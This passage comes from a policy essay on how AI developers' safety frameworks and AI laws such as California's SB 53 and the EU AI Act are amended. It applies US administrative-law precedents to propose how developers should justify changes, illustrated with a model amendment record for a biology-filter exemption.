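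Like the fast procedure in the Montreal Protocol, this one covers only a detail specified in advance. But the Commission can raise the figure as quickly as it can lower it.

Other changes take longer. Under Article 112, the Commission has to consider every year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can propose amendments at any time, but the Parliament and the Council usually have to pass them.

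Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also accept rules for updating their own frameworks. They must assess a framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. The assessment must cover both whether the framework is good enough and whether they have followed it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. They only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

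The table compares these procedures. The rule-maker must publish or submit any justification listed in the third column, but this requirement does not limit what the rule-maker may change.

| Text | Who can change it | Ground required | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main policy (version 3.0) | The board, on a proposal from two executives | None specified | Publication by the effective date |
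| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or designee | None specified | No deadline |
| A framework under SB 53, or the RAISE Act from 2027 | The developer | A justification for material changes | Within 30 days |
| A framework under the EU Code | The developer | An explanation of what changed and why | To the AI Office within five business days |
| Definitions in SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice | None, though the advice must rest on evidence | The usual legislative process |
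| The EU's computing threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Technological change | Three to six months |
| Duties in the EU AI Act | Mostly the Parliament and Council | None specified | The usual legislative process |

### Which text the duty to justify covers

OpenAI has two public frameworks for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026). In the newer document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The law's duty to justify changes therefore clearly covers the Frontier Governance Framework, but probably not the Preparedness Framework, which contains some of the company's most demanding commitments.

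| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation | Left out since 2025 | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| A model at the highest level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy it unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
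| Weaker safeguards because of a competitor | Possible under four conditions | No equivalent clause |
| Duty to publish reasons for a change | None in the text | Within 30 days, for material updates |

The legal document is broader in some ways, since it covers much smaller disasters and includes manipulation, which it does because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. European rules therefore brought back part of what OpenAI removed when it dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Both documents describe the highest level of hacking ability in nearly identical terms.

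The consequences of reaching that level are different. If OpenAI deleted the requirement to halt development from the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework would not change, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require a justification. If it changed a tier description in the Frontier Governance Framework, it would have to justify the change within 30 days, even though the practical effect might be smaller.

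This could soon matter, because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version has no safeguards standard for "Critical" models. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it hadn't done so when it rated Astra "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach develops, but it didn't offer them any power to approve the new text.

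The requirement to halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't say whether OpenAI must specify them in the framework itself or can do so in an internal document or a blog post. If either of those is enough, OpenAI can set the standard that ends the halt without amending the framework. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year but doesn't promise to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it did the review due in April 2026.

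SB 53 arguably covers the Preparedness Framework anyway. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit. OpenAI also writes in the newer document that the two "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it decides on releases. Changing that appendix would change how the legal document works without changing its text. The counterargument is that a company should be able to choose which document it will answer for, and OpenAI has clearly chosen the newer one. Until a court or the attorney general takes a position, a cautious developer would justify changes to both.

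Even if the duty to justify doesn't apply to the main policy, SB 53 still forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that quietly stopped following its main policy while still advertising it could break this rule, but a company that openly amended the policy without explanation probably wouldn't.

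In Europe there is also a third text, because OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller framework that it maintains under the Code. The Code's changelog is part of the fuller version, which goes to the AI Office, so regulators may learn the reasons for a change that the public sees only in outline.

Anthropic also separates its documents. Version 3.0 of its policy leaves laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance frameworks. That version took effect almost eight weeks after SB 53. Because Anthropic treats its main policy as voluntary, it could remove the commitment to pause without any clear legal duty to explain why, though it chose to explain the change at length. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, is quoted by thezvi as calling Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy and complaining that it lacks binding provisions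 on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly to Calvin's wider criticism of the company.

Companies have good reason to keep the documents separate. If every voluntary promise became legally enforceable, developers would be tempted to promise only the minimum. A separate document also lets regulators find the required information without searching through a longer policy. But compliance doesn't require separate documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on the EU Code, SB 53 and existing company policies to show what a single framework might look like.

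A better solution would be to separate the duty to comply from the duty to explain. A legislature could continue to enforce only the legal document, but require developers to publish a justification whenever they materially change any safety policy they present to the public. Having to explain a change is a much lighter burden than being unable to make it, so this would do little to discourage ambitious promises. It would also stop a developer from avoiding the duty to explain by moving a commitment from one document to another.

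### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

Legislatures don't usually have to justify amendments as SB 53 requires companies to, and their reasons can be just as hard to judge. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring rather than frontier models. The main group of duties was due to start on August 2, 2026, and will now start on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028.

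The Commission defended the delay on the grounds that the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing the EU's official technical standards, and that many member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies that follow the standards can normally presume that they comply with the law. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the duties meant, at greater cost and probably with worse results.

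Critics thought the proposed pause reflected a change in the Commission's preferences. More than a hundred civil-society groups called the wider package of changes to EU digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Large companies had been asking for a pause since mid-2025, and the Commission had made competitiveness one of its main priorities. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, even though the standards were already late, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

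The standards were late, and under the old priorities that would probably have justified some delay. But Article 41 of the AI Act already let the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies didn't deliver. Writing them would have taken time, perhaps many months, but a Commission determined to keep the original date could have started early. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, so it had helped to create the emergency it relied on, like the engine manufacturer in Mack Trucks.

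Other parts of the proposal are harder to attribute to the standards. For example, the Commission wanted to drop the duty to register certain systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk. Providers can register a system without a technical standard, so that change reflected a different view of how much paperwork the protection justified.

The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the reason for the delay. The main duties would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and the Commission can't prolong the delay by withholding its confirmation. But if the standards are ready in early 2027, the duties still won't apply until December, even though the reason for the delay will be gone.

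## Writing a justification that withstands review

US federal agencies must give reasons when they change a rule, which legislatures usually don't have to do when they change a law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has spent four decades working out what an agency must explain when it reverses itself. No court reviews a company's safety framework this way, but someone drafting an amendment to one can use most of the questions courts ask about an agency's explanation.

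### When a reason covers only part of the change

The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983) concerned a safety rule that an agency had repealed before it took effect. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had ordered carmakers to phase in restraints that work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, and NHTSA expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA repealed the whole requirement because it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion.

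All nine justices ruled against NHTSA on airbags, even though circumstances really had changed. If detachable belts don't work, an agency has a reason to stop accepting them. But NHTSA still believed that airbags saved lives, and in its statement of reasons it never discussed requiring airbags alone. The justices expected it to consider an alternative that was already in the rule, but not every conceivable one.

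Five of the nine justices also thought that NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. In one 1980 car model, 70% of people with automatic belts used them, compared with 31% of people with manual belts. The lower court had estimated that an increase of 13 percentage points, a third of that 39-point difference, would justify the rule's cost. NHTSA objected that the buyers of such cars weren't typical, and the majority accepted that an agency may discount a study for this reason. But NHTSA had ignored the fact that an automatic belt, once reattached, protects its user on every later trip, whereas a manual belt needs fastening each time.

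The Supreme Court agreed that an agency can repeal a rule because of serious doubts about whether it works, but the agency must normally also explain why it isn't looking for more evidence first. This requirement matters for frontier AI rules because a developer could cite uncertainty to justify almost any loosening of them. A developer that removes a filter because nobody knows whether it prevents harm still has to explain why it isn't testing the filter instead.

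NHTSA could have tried to repeal the rule again with better reasons. Instead, according to a later Justice Department brief, the government required automatic restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

### Whether a change needs better reasons than a new rule

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts, but for decades it took no action over a single swear word. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at an awards ceremony, the FCC announced that one word could be enough to violate the ban, and it later applied this policy to two Fox broadcasts. A lower court said the FCC had to explain why its original reasons for the lenient policy were no longer decisive. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) that the FCC didn't have to give that explanation.

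When an agency departs from a rule, it must show that it knows it is doing so. The new policy must be lawful and supported by good reasons, but the agency doesn't have to prove that these are better than the reasons for the old policy. It only has to believe the new policy is better, and the majority thought a deliberate change was sufficient evidence of that belief. The agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy is based on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

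The FCC passed review partly because it openly disowned its earlier rulings and didn't fine the broadcasters. It had no studies showing that a single swear word harms children, but the majority excused this because nobody could run a controlled experiment to find out. The justices contrasted this with data an agency could easily have collected. A developer can likewise say that nobody can ethically run a trial of real weapon-making, but it has no such excuse for not knowing how often testers get past its filter.

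Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should have to answer the question "Why did you change?" He imagined an official who tosses a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on. That is a reasonable way to make the first choice, but a terrible reason to switch sides 25 years later. Breyer complained that the FCC had based its old policy on a view of what the Constitution allowed, then dropped that view in 28 words.

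Justice Kennedy, who provided the fifth vote, wrote separately that an agency can't disregard its own earlier findings when they become inconvenient. A FindLaw article counts him with the dissenters and concludes that the majority's lenient view of policy change never had five votes. This seems wrong, because the official report lists him as joining the part of the opinion that contains that view.

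### New priorities as a reason

None of these opinions requires an agency to have new facts. In his partial dissent in the seatbelt case, Justice Rehnquist wrote that NHTSA's change of mind seemed related to the election of a president from another party. He called this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising costs and benefits, as long as the agency stayed within the limits Congress had set. He would therefore accept an amendment that passed the four-cell test only under the new weights. But he too ruled against NHTSA on airbags because it had given no explanation, so even in his view a new administration must still weigh the alternatives.

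Breyer was less permissive in the Fox case. He argued that because members of an independent commission have fixed terms and don't answer directly to voters, they can't make policy for purely political reasons or base it mainly on unexplained preferences. Justice Scalia, writing for four justices, replied that such commissions answer to Congress instead, and that members of a congressional committee had pressed the FCC for stricter enforcement only weeks before it changed its policy. Breyer did concede that an agency may sometimes have to explain a change, in the end, by saying that it now weighs the considerations differently.

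Both sides look for a connection between the rule-maker's preferences and an election, but they differ over how direct it has to be. A company has no such connection to the people its models might harm, so Breyer's position suits company frameworks better than Rehnquist's. A company can still cite a change in its priorities as a reason, but it should explain why the people who bear the risk ought to accept the change.

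### People who relied on the old rule

Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2016) concerned overtime pay for service advisers, who sell repairs at car dealerships. From 1978 the Department of Labor took the view that dealers could treat them as exempt from overtime rules, and dealers designed their pay around this. In 2011 the department reversed its position. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the department noted that the industry had relied on the old policy but "said almost nothing" about why it was changing it. The Supreme Court therefore gave the new regulation no weight in interpreting the law. The Court has since abandoned the doctrine that would have given the regulation weight, but agencies still have to explain such changes.

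In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the end of a programme that gave about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children renewable two-year protection from deportation, and let them work and receive some benefits. The department ended the programme in 2017 after the attorney general advised that it was unlawful. The acting secretary repeated NHTSA's mistake by not considering whether to keep only the protection from deportation, even though the legal objection was to the benefits. She also hadn't considered whether people had relied on the programme. The justices said she had to assess these people's interests and weigh them against her other concerns, though they didn't say those interests had to prevail.

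Nine months after the Department of Homeland Security decided to end DACA, a new secretary issued a memo with further reasons for the decision. The Supreme Court refused to consider most of them. An agency can explain its original reasons more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons, but it can't attach new reasons to an old decision. Otherwise, the public couldn't tell the agency's real reasons from arguments its lawyers thought of later. Eidelson (2020) defends this refusal in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, though he co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers. According to Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, Justice Kavanaugh would have accepted the later memo. His approach would have saved time, but it would let an agency act first and look for reasons afterwards.

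Some expectations don't count as reliance. The Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) concerned the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) refusal to let two companies sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* reports that a lower court had accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo" for giving the companies instructions and then imposing new requirements. The justices unanimously threw out that ruling. The National Law Review explains that they thought the lower court had misread ambiguous, heavily caveated guidance as a definite position. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) adds that a company's guess about how strictly an agency will enforce a rule isn't a serious reliance interest.

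If a developer fills its safety framework with "may" and "aim to", it can later say that it never committed to anything and so has nothing to explain. A justification for an amendment should therefore begin by quoting the old text and saying whether the developer had treated it as a commitment.

### Contrived reasons

An agency can give a lawful and sensible reason that isn't its real one. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since he took office, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that he had then approached the attorney general himself.

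In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court found that adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census was a reasonable choice on the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. But five justices sent the decision back because his stated reason seemed "contrived". They accepted that officials often also have unstated motives, and that this alone doesn't invalidate a decision, but the stated reason here explained almost nothing about why Ross had acted. The government printed the census forms without the question.

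This differs from the four-cell test, which concerns whether a stated reason would be enough to support an amendment. Ross's reason might have passed that test, but he hadn't acted on it. The order of events showed this, since he had chosen the outcome before anyone supplied the reason. A developer could do something similar by asking a friendly research group to recommend a looser threshold and then citing the recommendation. An amendment record should therefore include who first proposed the change and when.

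### When believing a rule was wrong isn't enough

The Supreme Court requires a stronger justification for overruling its own decisions than for an agency's change of policy. In Kimble v. Marvel (2015), an inventor had sold Marvel a toy patent in return for royalties with no end date. A 1964 precedent made such royalties unenforceable after the patent expired. The inventor argued that the precedent rested on bad economics, but six justices kept it. Writing for them, Justice Kagan required a "special justification" beyond the belief that the precedent was wrong. She found no later legal developments that had undermined it and no signs that it had proved unworkable. She also noted that Congress could change the law if it disagreed.

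Not every justice accepts this standard. In Gamble v. United States (2019), Justice Thomas argued that the Court shouldn't follow a precedent that is demonstrably wrong. In Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022), the majority overruled Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights for almost 50 years. The majority considered whether people had relied on Roe and whether its rule was workable, but it strongly emphasized how badly wrong it thought Roe had been. The three dissenters replied that the Court's membership was the main thing that had changed. The standard is also weak in practice because the justices decide for themselves whether they have met it, much as a company does when it amends its own framework.

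Most clauses in a framework don't need this much protection. A developer that finds a better test should be able to adopt it without showing that the old one has become unworkable. The stricter standard suits the few clauses that, like Holton's resolutions, are written to hold under pressure the developer already foresees. A developer that had given in to that pressure would say "We now think this was a mistake", so a developer amending one of these clauses should also have to identify something that has happened or come to light since it adopted the clause. Anthropic's original commitment to pause would have been an obvious candidate for this standard.

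The stricter standard for amendments might keep a bad clause in place for years, because nobody outside a company can correct its framework the way Congress could have corrected the 1964 precedent. The developer can reduce this risk by marking only a few clauses for that standard. It can also accept, as a special justification, proof that a clause was based on a factual mistake when it was written, if an outsider confirms the mistake.

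### What carries over to company frameworks

Even without a court to review its decisions, a company can openly acknowledge a change, address its own earlier findings and consider the obvious alternatives, just as an agency can. It can also make sure its reason justifies the whole amendment, not just part of it.

Reviewers of a company's amendment shouldn't defer to the company as judges defer to agencies. Judges defer because Congress gave the agencies their task and because judges don't want to make policy themselves. Neither reason applies to a regulator, customer or journalist, who can ask whether the company's new reasons are better than its old ones.

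Companies also face less scrutiny of their motives. The challengers in the census case obtained internal documents through a lawsuit, but outsiders rarely see how a developer reached a decision. Nobody can send a poorly explained amendment back to the company. Even where California's SB 53 requires a published justification, it sets no standard for the justification's quality.

Reliance also works differently under a safety framework. The car dealers wanted to keep a policy that benefited them, but many of the people who relied on a developer's old safety rule may never have used its product. A government may have put off legislation because the developer had promised safeguards, or another developer may have adopted a costly safeguard to match the first developer's. If the amendment tightens a rule, the affected people are more likely to be customers who built products on the model as it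 was before the change.

### A model amendment record

The record below is for a hypothetical amendment. A developer's biology filter applies to all users, and the developer wants to exempt laboratories whose identity an outside service has verified.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Old rule and its assumption | The filter applies to every user. The developer treated this as a commitment, and assumed that it couldn't tell real laboratories from impostors. |
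| New rule | Verified laboratories can ask about 40 listed vaccine techniques without the filter. This loosens the rule. |
| What changed, and when staff knew | An outside verification service opened in January. A product manager first proposed using it on February 12. The developer hasn't changed its view of how dangerous an unfiltered model is, or how it weighs that danger. |
| Evidence, and who checked it | Testers posing as laboratories applied 60 times and failed every time, so the true success rate is probably below 5%. A university group designed the test, kept the raw results and was free to publish them. |
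| Alternatives rejected | Removing the filter for everyone, because the evidence covers only verified laboratories. Reviewing each question by hand, because laboratories waited two days for answers in a trial. Testing for another year first, because this would cost laboratories $20 million and the developer can withdraw the exemption within a day. |
| Effect on current models | The exemption covers models A and B from June 1. Model C, which is more capable and due for release in September, keeps the full filter. |
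| Who relied on the old rule | A health agency mentions the filter in its advice to hospitals, and two customers mention it in contracts. The developer told all three on April 3. The agency asked for monthly counts of exempt users, and the developer agreed. |
| Dissenting views | One of five internal reviewers objected that impostors could keep applying until they succeeded. The developer now allows each organisation one application a year. She still objects, because an impostor could invent several organisations. |
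| Next review | December 1, or within a week of any impostor getting through. The exemption ends on December 31 unless the board renews it. |

The developer should attach its calculation. Suppose that, without verification, the exemption would create a 0.05% yearly chance that an impostor causes a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $50 million a year, more than the $20 million a year that the filter costs real laboratories. If verification lets through at most 5% of impostors, that chance falls to at most 0.0025%. The developer adds 0.0015% for misuse by staff at real laboratories, for a total of at most 0.004%, or $4 million a year in expected harm. This is less than the filter's $20 million cost, so the new circumstances justify the exemption under the old weights.

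The dissent shows that this result is fragile. An impostor who had a 5% chance of success on each application and could apply ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The risk from impostors would then be 0.02%, or $20 million a year, and once the risk from laboratory staff is added, the exemption would do slightly more harm than good. The limit on applications is therefore essential to the amendment, and the university group should test the reviewer's remaining objection next. If the developer had left her objection out, readers would have had to find the problem themselves.

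Staff should finish the record before the board votes, and the developer should date anything it adds later. Otherwise, the record could become a more detailed version of the memo that arrived nine months late.

### A weak version of the same record

The developer could instead have published this: "We have refined our biology safeguards to reflect the latest evidence. Extensive testing shows that our verification process is robust. This update supports legitimate science and brings us into line with industry practice. We will continue to review our approach."

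Every sentence might be true, but the note would hardly help anyone judge the amendment.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "refined our biology safeguards" | It hides the fact that some users no longer face the filter. An agency that obscured a change like this could fail the test in the Fox case. |
| "the latest evidence" | It names no finding, and it suggests that the model is less dangerous than the developer had thought. The real reason is a new verification service. |
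| "Extensive testing shows that our verification process is robust" | It leaves out who did the testing, how many attempts they made and how high the true success rate could be. |
| "supports legitimate science" | It would justify removing the filter for everyone just as well, so it doesn't explain why the developer chose this exemption over the alternatives. |
| "into line with industry practice" | It adds a second reason without naming a competitor or saying whether this reason would be enough alone. |
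| "continue to review" | It sets no date and names no event that would trigger a review. |

The note also leaves out model C, the health agency and the reviewer who objected. These are probably the easiest omissions to miss, because the note gives readers no reason to wonder whether anyone had relied on the old rule or disagreed with the new one.

One line is enough to record a change that isn't material, such as a corrected date or a repaired link. A developer that had to write a full record for every such edit might put off useful corrections. After an emergency, the developer can complete the full record when it replaces the temporary rule.

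The record remains useful after the amendment takes effect. If the verification service closed in August, the developer's stated reason for the exemption would no longer hold. The developer should then restore the filter or make and record a new decision, even if it had since thought of other reasons to keep the exemption.
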